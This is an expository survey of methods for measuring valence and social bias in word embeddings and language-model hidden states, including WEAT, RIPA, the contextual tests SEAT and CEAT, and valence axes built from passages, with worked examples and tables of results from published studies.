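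Valence is a poor fit for this method because its seed words don't form natural pairs. For example, "vomit" is no more the opposite of "rainbow" than of "diploma". In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) shuffled the pairs. For gender, the dominant direction disappeared, as it should if the pairs carry real information. For the pleasant and unpleasant lists, shuffling could produce a first component that explained more of the variation than the original pairing did. A high share of explained variation is therefore no evidence that the component is valence. A better check is whether the differences between paired words are roughly parallel. According to Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial on these methods, Boutyline and Johnston found in 2023 that this parallelism predicted an axis's accuracy better than other measures of reliability did.

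A linear classifier can find a valence axis without pairing the words. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two lists. The valence axis is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Only the words closest to the boundary determine this axis, whereas every word counts equally towards a difference of means.

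The main risk is that a classifier will use any feature that separates the lists, whether or not it is valence. With 50 seed words and vectors of 300 numbers, a flat boundary can almost always separate the lists perfectly, even if someone assigns the words to the lists at random. Perfect accuracy on the seed words is therefore no evidence that the axis measures valence, so the axis must be tested on words that the classifier has not seen.

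The difference of means is a sensible default for valence in static embeddings because it needs no pairs and has no settings to adjust. A classifier may be worth the added complexity for hidden states, where a few very large values that have little to do with meaning can dominate the averages. Seeds can also be longer than single words. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds its valence vector from passages about states such as contentment and dread.

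### RIPA

The association score depends on cosines, which ignore the lengths of the seed vectors. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argued that this makes the WEAT overstate bias.

Their argument concerns GloVe and skip-gram word2vec, which in effect compress a large table of how often words occur together. They call a word unbiased between two seed words, x and y, if its table entries for x and y are equal. If the compression were perfect, the word's dot products with x and y would also be equal. But cosine similarity divides each dot product by the length of the seed vector, and in these models length depends on how common the word is. An unbiased word will therefore have an association score of zero only if x and y are equally common.

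An unbiased target term can look unpleasant simply because the pleasant seed word has a longer vector than the unpleasant one. For example, if the target is (1, 0), the pleasant seed is (3, 4) and the unpleasant seed is (3, 0), both dot products are 3. The pleasant seed has length 5 and the unpleasant one has length 3, so the cosines are 0.6 and 1, and the association score is −0.4. Comparing two groups doesn't necessarily remove this distortion, because it is larger for terms closely related to both seeds than for terms loosely related to them.

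Ethayarajh and colleagues noted that the problem often goes unnoticed for gender because "man" and "woman" are about equally common, but that pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. This fits what van Loon and colleagues found with names on Twitter. The proof shows only that the score can be wrong, not that any particular WEAT result is too high. In the example, the distortion would hide a mildly pleasant association just as easily as it creates an unpleasant one.

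Their other argument is that with one target term in each group, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. A researcher can then get either answer by changing the seeds. With "masculine" and "feminine" as seeds, "door" was more male than "curtain", but with "man" and "woman" it was more female. In both cases d had its maximum magnitude and p was 0.

When we count ties, however, p cannot be below 0.5 with only two terms, so neither result is significant. Two words are too few for the test anyway, and longer lists are harder to manipulate. But the example shows that two seed pairs for what seems to be the same concept can put the same words in the opposite order.

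Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) instead:

RIPA(w) = w · b

Here b is the first principal component of the differences between paired seed words, scaled to length 1. With a single pair, b = (x − y) / ‖x − y‖, where the double bars mean length. RIPA is a plain projection that keeps the lengths of all the vectors. In the example, x − y is (0, 4) and b is (0, 1), so the target's RIPA is 0, as it should be.

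With one pair of seeds and perfect compression, the RIPA of a skip-gram vector is proportional to log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)], the same kind of ratio as in the count-based measure that Valentini and colleagues tried. The score can therefore be interpreted in terms of the text, unlike the WEAT's score. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this property to test whether training exaggerates the associations in the text. They trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's gender score with the score predicted from the text.

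For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors, a negligible change. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, such as "nurse" and "architect", it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. This is probably because the vectors for two words, such as "nurse" and "woman", can move closer together when the words appear near the same other words, as well as when they appear near each other. A large gap in the vectors may therefore overstate how strongly the text itself links a group with unpleasant words.

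RIPA solves less of the problem for valence than for gender. It needs paired seeds, which is one reason *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) didn't use it for indirect stereotypes, and it has the same weaknesses as principal components. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the choice of pair to make little difference as long as all the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. "Man" and "woman" may have roughly the same difference vector as "king" and "queen", but there is no reason to expect "rainbow" and "vomit" to match other pairs of pleasant and unpleasant words. RIPA's link to co-occurrence also depends on how skip-gram and GloVe work, so it doesn't carry over to the hidden states of language models, where RIPA is just another projection.

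Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately left a significance test out of RIPA. Whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occur together, and the vectors don't contain that information.

### Why zero need not mean neutral

A positive projection can be read as pleasant, a negative one as unpleasant and zero as neutral only if the axis is at right angles to everything the vectors have in common. *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2019), for example, relies on this reading when it treats a RIPA of zero as a lack of bias.

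Suppose two terms have the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1). The first number is the same for both and has nothing to do with valence. The second number is valence, and the terms are equally far from zero in opposite directions. A perfect axis would be (0, 1), with projections of 1 and −1. But estimates are never perfect, and the researcher gets (0.1, 0.995), which is off by about six degrees. The projections become:

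- 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.995 = 1.995
- 10 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.995 = 0.005

Both terms now look pleasant or neutral. If the axis had tilted the other way, to (−0.1, 0.995), the projections would be −0.005 and −1.995, and both terms would look unpleasant. The difference between the projections is 1.99 in either case, close to the correct value of 2. A component that both terms share therefore shifts their scores equally and cancels in the difference, but it can easily change the signs of the scores.

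Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of their gender direction, with "female" further out. They guessed that this was because writers mostly use "male" where it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". Someone who looked only at the sign would conclude that "male" is a feminine word, but the difference between the two words is in the right direction.

Taking the difference between two projections removes the irrelevant component only when both terms have the same amount of it. If one term is (12, 1) and the other is (10, 1), they have the same valence, but the tilted axis gives them projections of 2.195 and 1.995. The gap of 0.2 comes entirely from the irrelevant first number. This could happen if one term is much rarer than the other or belongs to a different part of speech, so it helps to compare terms that are similar in frequency and part of speech.

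One remedy is to subtract the average vector of a broad sample of words before projecting. In the example, subtracting (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which project to 0.995 and −0.995. Zero then means "average for this sample", so the scores depend on which words are in the sample. Another option is to put zero halfway between the pleasant and unpleasant seed words, but that point is neutral only if the two lists are equally extreme.

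People's ratings offer a firmer reference point. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, fit an axis f so that, for each rated word,

w · f ≈ c × rating + b

The numbers c and b convert between the scale of the ratings and the scale of the projections. If c is 0.5 and b is 1.2, a word with a neutral rating of 3 out of 5 should have a projection of about 2.7. A term at 1.0 is below that neutral point, so it would be unpleasant even though its projection is positive. Erk and Apidianaki found that ratings improved the axis most for properties where seed words alone gave a poor one, though they didn't design the method to measure bias.

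For a study of bias, the rated words should be ordinary ones such as "chair" and "gift", because ratings of groups of people would build the raters' own prejudices into the scale. Even then, a score at the neutral point means only that a group term is as pleasant as a neutral ordinary word. It doesn't establish that terms for people should score there.

### The choice of seed words

The axis depends on the words at its ends, whichever method a researcher uses. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reprints the 25 unpleasant words for the test of racial names. Some, such as "vomit", "stink" and "rotten", mainly convey unpleasantness. Others relate to crime ("murder", "assault", "jail" and "kill") or describe things that happen to people ("poverty", "divorce" and "cancer"). The list for flowers and insects also contains "prison".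 At the pleasant end, "diploma", "diamond" and "vacation" suggest money as well as pleasantness.

A group's name could therefore score low because newspapers often mention the group in crime reports or because researchers study its high poverty rate. This hardly affects comparisons of flowers with insects, but it matters a great deal for racial groups, which differ in their rates of poverty and imprisonment and in how often the news links them with crime.

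The crime words can affect the result even if they make up a small part of the list. Each unpleasant word has a weight of 1/25. If a name's cosine with each of four crime words rises by 0.25 and nothing else changes, its association score falls by 4 × 0.25 / 25 = 0.04. Even a change this small can produce a large effect size.

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 well-known papers on bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier research, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear. Some lists contained the stereotypes they were supposed to detect. One list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", so it would make overweight or older people look ugly by definition. Another pair of lists was meant to contrast Black and White surnames, but both contained Harris and Robinson. The resulting axis barely separated the two lists, scoring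 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by imagining a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word vectors on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female words lay to the average unpleasant word. The lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography, so the scholar would have found a difference between the genres with some lists but not with others.

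Some of this variation is legitimate. One list began with "she" and "her", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny", and reviewers may well write differently about those women. But a paper that uses only one list and reports a result about "women" hides the choice of list. The collections of reviews were also fairly small, at 14 and 25 million words, which makes vectors less stable. Size can't fully explain the variation, though, because Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in the much larger set of vectors from Google News.

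A researcher can test an axis by rebuilding it without one seed word at a time. Erk and Apidianaki describe a check by Lucy and colleagues in which each omitted word should still fall nearer its own end of the new axis. This identifies words that don't belong, but it wouldn't flag "jail", because "jail" is clearly unpleasant. To test whether a result depends on crime, the researcher has to remove all the crime words together. If the gap between two groups then shrinks sharply, much of it came from crime rather than from unpleasantness in general.

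### A separate axis for crime

Removing the crime words gives a cleaner measure of valence, but measuring criminal associations takes a second axis. This axis could run from the average vector of ordinary words such as "table" and "walk" to the average vector of crime words such as "burglary" and "felony", so that a higher projection means a closer association with crime. Because crime is unpleasant, the new axis will also point partly towards the unpleasant end of the valence axis, and unpleasant words unrelated to crime will score too high on it.

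The solution is to subtract the part of the crime axis that lies along the valence axis. If c is the crime axis and v is a valence axis of length 1, the corrected axis is:

c′ = c − (c · v) v

For example, if v is (1, 0) and c is (−0.6, 0.8), their dot product is −0.6. Then c′ is (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1.

| Word | Vector | Valence | Crime, uncorrected | Crime, valence removed |
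|---|---|---|---|---|
| grief | (−3, 0) | −3.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| burglar | (−1, 3) | −1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| detective | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

On the uncorrected axis, "grief" gets a higher crime score than "detective" because it is so unpleasant. Once valence is removed, the score for "grief" drops to zero and the score for "detective" rises to 2. A group term that falls where "grief" does has an unpleasant association but no criminal one, while a term near "burglar" has both. The standard WEAT could give these two group terms the same score.

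The unpleasant words used to build the valence axis for this calculation should have nothing to do with crime. If these words include "murder" and "jail", the axis partly represents crime, and subtracting it would also remove some of the association the researcher wants to measure.

As "detective" shows, the corrected axis measures how closely a word is tied to the subject of crime, whether the word refers to detectives, victims or burglars. A group that often suffers hate crimes could therefore score as high as one that newspapers often accuse of theft. Separating those cases would take further seed words, such as "offender" at one end and "victim" at the other.

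Subtracting one direction also may not remove all the valence. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) removed a valence axis from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, then retrained a classifier to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The classifier's score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nearly all the information about sentiment was still available in other directions, and a crime axis could capture some of it.

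Researchers can use human ratings to check the corrected crime axis. They can choose crime words and non-crime words that people rate as equally unpleasant, such as "burglary" and "toothache" if their ratings match, and leave them out when building the axes. The corrected axis should separate the two sets. It should also give about the same scores to pleasant and unpleasant words unrelated to crime. If the unpleasant words score higher, some valence remains in the axis.

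## Measuring valence when a word's vector depends on its context

The association tests described so far need one vector for each word. A language model gives "Katie" one hidden state in "This is Katie" and another in "The judges disqualified Katie", and both change from layer to layer. To run the WEAT, a researcher has to choose the sentences, the layer and, if the model splits the name into several tokens, which token to use. These choices can change the size and even the sign of the result.

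### Template sentences

The simplest solution is to put each word into short sentences that add little meaning, such as "This is Katie" or "There is love". *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). The model turns each sentence into a single vector, and the researcher applies the WEAT's formulas to these vectors.

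The table gives d for three language models from 2018 and, for comparison, for plain averages of GloVe word vectors. A positive d means flowers or European American names lie closer to the pleasant words.

| Contrast | Input | GloVe average | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects | single words | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flowers vs insects | sentences | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
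| European American vs African American names | single words | 1.41 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| European American vs African American names | sentences | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The language models scored as less biased than GloVe, but they also separated flowers from insects poorly, so their low scores for names are weak evidence. May and colleagues warned readers not to take those scores as a lack of bias.

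Closely related tests also disagreed. If a model associates men with maths and women with the arts, it should give a similar result when science replaces maths. For BERT, p was 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. For GPT, it was 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues suspected that the templates carried more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these models.

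*Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) traced some of the trouble to a programming error. The original code gave ELMo each sentence as a string of characters instead of a list of words, so the model processed single letters. Correcting this raised ELMo's d for flowers and insects from 0.42 to 1.18 and its d for names from −0.38 to 0.37. The names test, which is meant to measure racial bias, also seems too sensitive to small details. The error did not affect BERT, yet d for names in its smaller version rose from 0.02 to 0.68, probably because Husse and Spitz had tidied the templates and used a slightly different copy of the model.

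A sentence vector also mixes the name with the words around it. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, instead used the hidden state of the word itself within the template. Husse and Spitz ran a test on BERT that compares White men's names with Black women's names on stereotypes about each group. The effect size d was −0.53 with sentence vectors and 1.49 with the names' own hidden states. Across their tests, sentence vectors usually gave smaller effects, which suggests that the surrounding words obscure part of the association.

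### Many contexts instead of a few

A handful of templates covers very little of how people use a word. If each of the WEAT's four lists has five words and each word appears in only two sentences, there are already 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to choose one hidden state per word, and each can give a different d. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, therefore treated the effect as a distribution. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws a random Reddit comment for each word, computes d from the words' hidden states in those comments, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then combines the results with a method that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials:

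combined d = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in sample i, Vᵢ is the variance within that sample and σ² is the variance between samples. In a normal meta-analysis, Vᵢ measures the uncertainty of dᵢ. Guo and Caliskan instead used the variance of the association scores, which is on a different scale, so the weighted result is probably close to a plain average.

| Contrast | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
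|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Musical instruments vs weapons | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European American vs African American names | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

Guo and Caliskan concluded that GPT-2 was the least biased of the four models. But weapons also scored as more pleasant than musical instruments in GPT-2, so the test probably failed to measure valence in that model at all.

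Readers can't detect this from the p-values, because nearly all are below 10⁻³⁰. In GPT-2, d for names was −0.19 when Guo and Caliskan drew comments separately for each model, and 0.09 when they used the same comments for all models. Both results had p below 10⁻³⁰, despite having opposite signs.

This happens because p depends on how many samples the researcher draws. Suppose the effect sizes average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.5 / √10,000 = 0.005, so the average is six standard errors from zero and p is tiny. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.016 and p is about 0.06. Five of Guo and Caliskan's tests were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000, although no combined effect size differed by as much as 0.1 between the two sample sizes. Drawing more comments gives a more precise average for the same words in the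 same model, but it provides no evidence about other words for the same groups.

The distribution is useful because it shows whether an association holds in most contexts or only in some. Husse and Spitz also reproduced most of the results, then varied the choices that the method leaves open. In OPT, a small model from 2022, d for names was 0.21 with Reddit comments and −0.21 with templates. When they replaced the names with terms such as "Italian American" and "Nigerian American", the gap vanished or slightly reversed in all five models they tested. Names may carry associations with class or age that these terms lack, so a result for names may not hold for the group.

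### Anisotropy

Hidden states tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, which helps explain why the tests failed on GPT-2. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that anisotropy generally increases in higher layers. In GPT-2's last layer, the hidden states of two randomly chosen words have an average cosine similarity of almost 1.

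The previous section's terms (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite valences but a cosine of 0.98. A large number that all the vectors share would mostly cancel when the WEAT subtracts one average cosine from another. Large numbers that vary for reasons unrelated to valence distort the result more. Suppose each vector has one number that all words share, one for grammar and one for valence. The pleasant seed word is (10, 3, 1) and the unpleasant one is (10, 0, −1).

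| Target term | Vector | Cosine, pleasant seed | Cosine, unpleasant seed | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unpleasant word | (10, 3, −1) | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.024 |
| A pleasant word | (10, 0, 1) | 0.958 | 0.980 | −0.022 |

Both scores have the wrong sign, because the two seed words differ more in grammar than in valence.

*VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) introduced the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test, which applies ValNorm's check against human ratings to the hidden states at every layer of a 12-layer GPT-2. When each word was placed after "This is", the top layer's correlation with human ratings was only 0.32 on Bellezza and colleagues' word list. In that layer, 8 of the 768 numbers in each vector made up more than 80% of its length. Wolfe and Caliskan subtracted the average vector and removed the first eight principal components, which raised the correlation to 0.76. The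 top layer therefore did contain the words' valence, but cosine similarity measured it poorly before this correction.

The removed components were useful to the model. They predicted whether the next word would be a noun slightly better than the rest of the vector did. GPT-2 predicts the next word, so it makes sense that its last layer contains a lot of information about that word.

After the removal, eight of ten WEAT tests on GPT-2 gave larger effects in the stereotyped direction, so GPT-2's bias scores had been low partly because of how they were measured. But the effects for some tests, especially those with names, varied with the number of components removed. A researcher could choose the number that gives the result they prefer, unless an independent check, such as the human ratings, determines it in advance.

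### Layers and split words

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested how the surrounding sentence affects a word's measured valence. They put words into random Reddit comments, into the neutral template, and into sentences that clash with their valence, such as "It is very pleasant to think of vomit". At layer 8, the correlations with human ratings were within 0.01 of one another in all three settings. By layer 11, the correlation was still 0.76 in the neutral template but had fallen to 0.55 in the clashing sentences. Middle layers are therefore better for measuring a word's own valence, because upper layers reflect more of its context.

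Words that the model splits into several tokens are harder to measure. From a list of 13,915 rated words, Wolfe and Caliskan compared 5,494 split words with the same number of whole ones. The whole words had a correlation of 0.70 at the start of the network. The split words reached at most 0.46, at layer 8, when the researchers used the last token. A middle token often means little by itself, and GPT-2 cannot use the tokens that come after it.

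This is a problem for studies of names, because models tend to split rare words, and many of the African American names in the WEAT are rare. A test could then compare accurate vectors for one group with poor vectors for the other. The result can also depend on which token is used. Husse and Spitz found that d for names in OPT was 0.64 with the first piece of each word and −0.09 with the last, although they concluded that this choice made no difference overall. Wolfe and Caliskan did not control for frequency, so some of the gap between whole and split words may come from rarity rather than splitting.

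### The valence of "person"

Because context changes a word's vector, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the neutral word "person" after a description of someone, instead of measuring the group term itself. The target is then the same common word in every phrase, so differences in the target's frequency or tokenization cannot explain a gap between groups, though the descriptions can still differ in both.

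The method has four steps:

1. Give the model each of the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant seed words by itself, and record its hidden state.
2. Train a support vector machine on the two lists to get the valence axis.
3. Build phrases that end in "person" and contain one term from each of twelve pairs, such as "young" or "old". This gives 2¹², or 4,096, phrases.
4. Project the top-layer hidden state of "person" onto the axis. For each pair, compute d between the 2,048 phrases with the first term and the 2,048 with the second.

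Before measuring bias, the researchers checked the axis against the ratings by Bellezza and colleagues. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, the correlation with those ratings was 0.81 using the classifier's axis and 0.56 using cosine similarity. The classifier also did better in the top layers of the other four models: 0.74 against 0.39 in XLNet, 0.73 against 0.53 in ALBERT, 0.83 against 0.78 in T5, and 0.48 against 0.33 in RoBERTa. GPT-Neo's best layer was the sixteenth of 24, at 0.87, but they used the top layer because context has the most influence there.

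This is good evidence that the axis tracks valence for ordinary words in most of the models, although the overlap between the seed words and the rated list may have raised the correlations, as with ValNorm. The comparison changes both the way of finding the axis and the measure, from cosine to projection, so it doesn't establish which change helped. It also uses words by themselves, whereas the study of bias applies the axis to a word at the end of a long phrase.

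The table gives d for all twelve pairs. A positive value means that "person" was more pleasant after the first term.

| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| young vs old | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
| thin vs fat | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| tall vs short | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.86 |
| smart vs stupid | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
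| educated vs ignorant | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| literate vs illiterate | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| affluent vs destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
| white vs black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| heterosexual vs homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Christian vs Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| cisgender vs transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
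| male vs female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 |

Only the pairs for sexual orientation and gender identity have the same sign in all five models. The average of 0.60 for "cisgender" and "transgender" comes mostly from ALBERT and RoBERTa, and the median is 0.24. For race, religion and age, which term scores as more pleasant varies by model.

"Stupid" and "ignorant" can serve as a check, like the insects in the WEAT, because both are plainly insults. T5 fails with both words, and "stupid" makes almost no difference in ALBERT, which has the largest gap for "transgender". RoBERTa passes with both, but its axis matched human ratings worst. GPT-Neo is the only model that does well on both the insult check and the comparison with human ratings, so its d of 0.24, a small effect by convention, is the most credible of the five.

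Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues also noted that GPT-Neo, the largest model, had the most effects of at least 0.50. This fits earlier findings that larger models are more biased. However, two of GPT-Neo's six effects of that size are for "stupid" and "ignorant", and a model that represents the meaning of insults more accurately will have more of these effects even if it is no more prejudiced.

The rows for literacy and sex probably contain an error. In the researchers' plot of average projections for GPT-Neo, "male" and "literate" have exactly the same value, which is also the average for all 4,096 phrases. A simple text search would produce this, since "female" contains "male" and "illiterate" contains "literate". The researchers would then have compared the female phrases with all the phrases, which halves the gap. If the same code produced the results for T5, its d for "male" and "female"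 should be about −1.8 instead of −0.93.

In GPT-Neo, all the average projections are negative, ranging from −0.42 for "affluent" to −1.48 for "destitute". Zero isn't necessarily neutral, so this doesn't show that the model associates every kind of person with unpleasantness.

### Weaknesses of the design

Nearly half of the p-values in the study are below 10⁻³⁰, which greatly overstates the evidence because the 4,096 phrases are recombinations of the same 24 words. Every combination occurs once, so each pair of words accounts for d²/4 of the variation in the scores. In GPT-Neo, the twelve pairs together account for nearly 90% of the variation, so the overall average and the gap for each pair are almost enough to predict all 4,096 scores.

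A tiny p-value therefore means that the gap between "cisgender" and "transgender" holds across combinations of the other eleven descriptions. It doesn't show that other terms for the same people, such as "trans", would give the same result. As with "door" and "curtain" in the previous section, one word per group is too few for a significance test, and a better test would use several.

The same calculation weakens the study's suggestion that biases intensify one another for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. If the effects of the descriptions in GPT-Neo mostly add up, combining them has little extra effect. A person with several low-scoring descriptions still scores lower than a person with one, but the difference is roughly the sum of the separate gaps.

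The size of d also depends on which other pairs are in the phrase, because they contribute to the standard deviation. "Affluent" and "destitute" account for about 30% of the variation in GPT-Neo. Without them, the effect sizes for the other pairs would rise by about 20%, even if the gaps stayed the same. The values are therefore hard to compare with those from tests that use shorter phrases.

People don't normally write phrases like these. One is "a young thin tall smart educated illiterate affluent white heterosexual Christian cisgender male person", and a quarter of the phrases, including this one, describe the person as both "educated" and "illiterate". The model was trained on little or no text like this, so its response may be a poor guide to how it processes "a transgender person" in an ordinary sentence. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested using more natural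 contexts in future work.

Trying every word order would have taken about 2 trillion phrases, but using a random order for each phrase would have needed no more phrases than the fixed order. Distance from "person" is not the only influence, since GPT-Neo has a larger gap for "young" and "old", which come at the beginning of the phrase, than for "male" and "female", which come at the end.

A smaller experiment on GPT-Neo did vary the word order. It tested all 3,840 possible phrases from five pairs of words, one each for race, sex, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation. "Transgender" appeared in 93% of the most unpleasant tenth of the phrases and "homosexual" in more than 99%, so word order cannot explain the direction of these results in GPT-Neo. But the percentages do not measure the size of the gaps, because even a modest gap can produce percentages this high when the other words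 matter less. Weaker results were less stable. "Muslim" was slightly more pleasant than "Christian" in the long phrases, but "Christian" appeared in 65% of the most pleasant short ones.

Some of the words have other meanings that could affect their scores. "White" and "black" are also colours, and people use "black" for bad moods and disasters. The word "person" should make the racial meaning clear, but GPT-Neo processes the adjective before it reaches "person".

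Another difficulty is that people rarely mention traits they take for granted. English-speaking writers tend to mention that someone is white, heterosexual or cisgender only when the trait is relevant, for example in a discussion of discrimination. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues suggested that this might explain why "white" scored slightly lower than "black" in GPT-Neo. The same habit also complicates the result for "cisgender", a word that appears mostly in writing about gender. Adding phrases with no description of race or gender identity would let researchers see whether "transgender" lowers the valence of "person" or "cisgender" raises it.

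### What later work kept

The five models date from 2019 to 2021, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use. Researchers used the "person" design again in 2026 to look for criminal associations, and newer studies still test their measures against people's ratings of words. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) projected 44,728 rated words onto a valence axis in a language model and found a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings at the best layer. The correlation for arousal was only 0.23.

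*RPAM* (2026) tested a new association measure on GPT-2 and the newer model Mistral, using the 1986 list by Bellezza and colleagues. In one comparison, the correlations with human ratings were 0.79 and 0.85 in two templates, but they fell to −0.37 and 0.02 without normalising the scores. The choice of template still matters. In one set of tests on a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.44 with one template and 0.77 with the other.

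## Finding a valence axis in the hidden states of large language models

Recent studies mostly build the valence axis from whole passages instead of single words. A passage about relief or dread resembles a model's training text more than the word "vomit" alone does, and averaging over hundreds of passages makes the axis depend less on any one template.

### The recipe

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, by Cameron Berg and Caspar Kaiser, sets out a clear version of the method. It has five steps:

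1. Collect contrasting passages. Berg and Kaiser had Claude write first-person passages of two to four sentences, with 56 for each of four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They also had it write 96 neutral passages.
2. Choose a layer. They used the middle one, which is layer 32 of 64 in the open model OLMo-2-32B.
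3. Choose the token positions. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a passage, which gave one vector per passage.
4. Average the vectors of the 224 pleasant passages, do the same for the 224 unpleasant ones, and subtract the unpleasant average from the pleasant one.
5. Find the ten directions along which the neutral passages vary most, and remove them from the difference.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to one formula:

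v = (I − UᵀU)(h̄₊ − h̄₋)

Here h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the pleasant and unpleasant averages, v is the valence axis, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. U is a matrix with ten rows, one for each direction to remove, and each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying U by a vector gives the vector's projections onto the ten directions. Multiplying Uᵀ (U with its rows turned into columns) by those ten numbers rebuilds the part of the vector that lies along the ten directions. Subtracting that part leaves an axis at right angles to all ten. The same calculation, with one direction instead of ten, removed valence from the crime axis.

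Suppose hidden states have only three numbers, and U has a single row, (1, 0, 0), because neutral passages differ mainly in the first number. If the pleasant average is (4, 3, 2) and the unpleasant average is (1, 1, −2), the difference is (3, 2, 4). Subtracting its projection onto the row, (3, 0, 0), gives v = (0, 2, 4).

The last step addresses a problem Wolfe and Caliskan found in GPT-2, where a few large components unrelated to valence dominated the vectors. But it removes only components that vary across the neutral passages. If many unpleasant passages mention hospitals and no neutral ones do, the axis will keep a component for hospitals, which will lower the score of "cancer patient."

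Keeping the vocabulary constant is another way to stop the axis from picking up topics. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a dataset whose input texts contain no emotion words. The researchers guided the model to express different emotions in response, so the wording of these texts could not explain differences in its hidden states. But whatever specifies the emotion must still differ.

Other studies vary this method. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They had access to the model's hidden states because they worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, starting from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. They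 then subtracted the average for all emotions to get one vector per emotion. Finally, they removed enough neutral directions to account for half of the variation in neutral text, although their main findings held without this step.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* used Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, and took only the hidden state of each comment's last token. It fitted the axis to the model's own valence ratings of the emotion words. Fitting it to people's ratings instead gave almost the same direction, with cosines above 0.9 at every layer of all three models.

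### Agreement with human ratings

In these models, emotions differ mainly in valence. The first principal component of 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for 26% of their variation. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, it correlated at 0.81 with the pleasantness ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues treated this as a basic check and thought much simpler models of text might pass it too.

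Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, studied valence and arousal together. They asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments, kept the comments the model labeled correctly, and trained a classifier to separate the hidden states for each pair of emotions. The easier a pair was to separate, the further apart they placed the two emotions on a map. They rotated and rescaled the map to fit people's ratings of the emotion words. The fit was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B.

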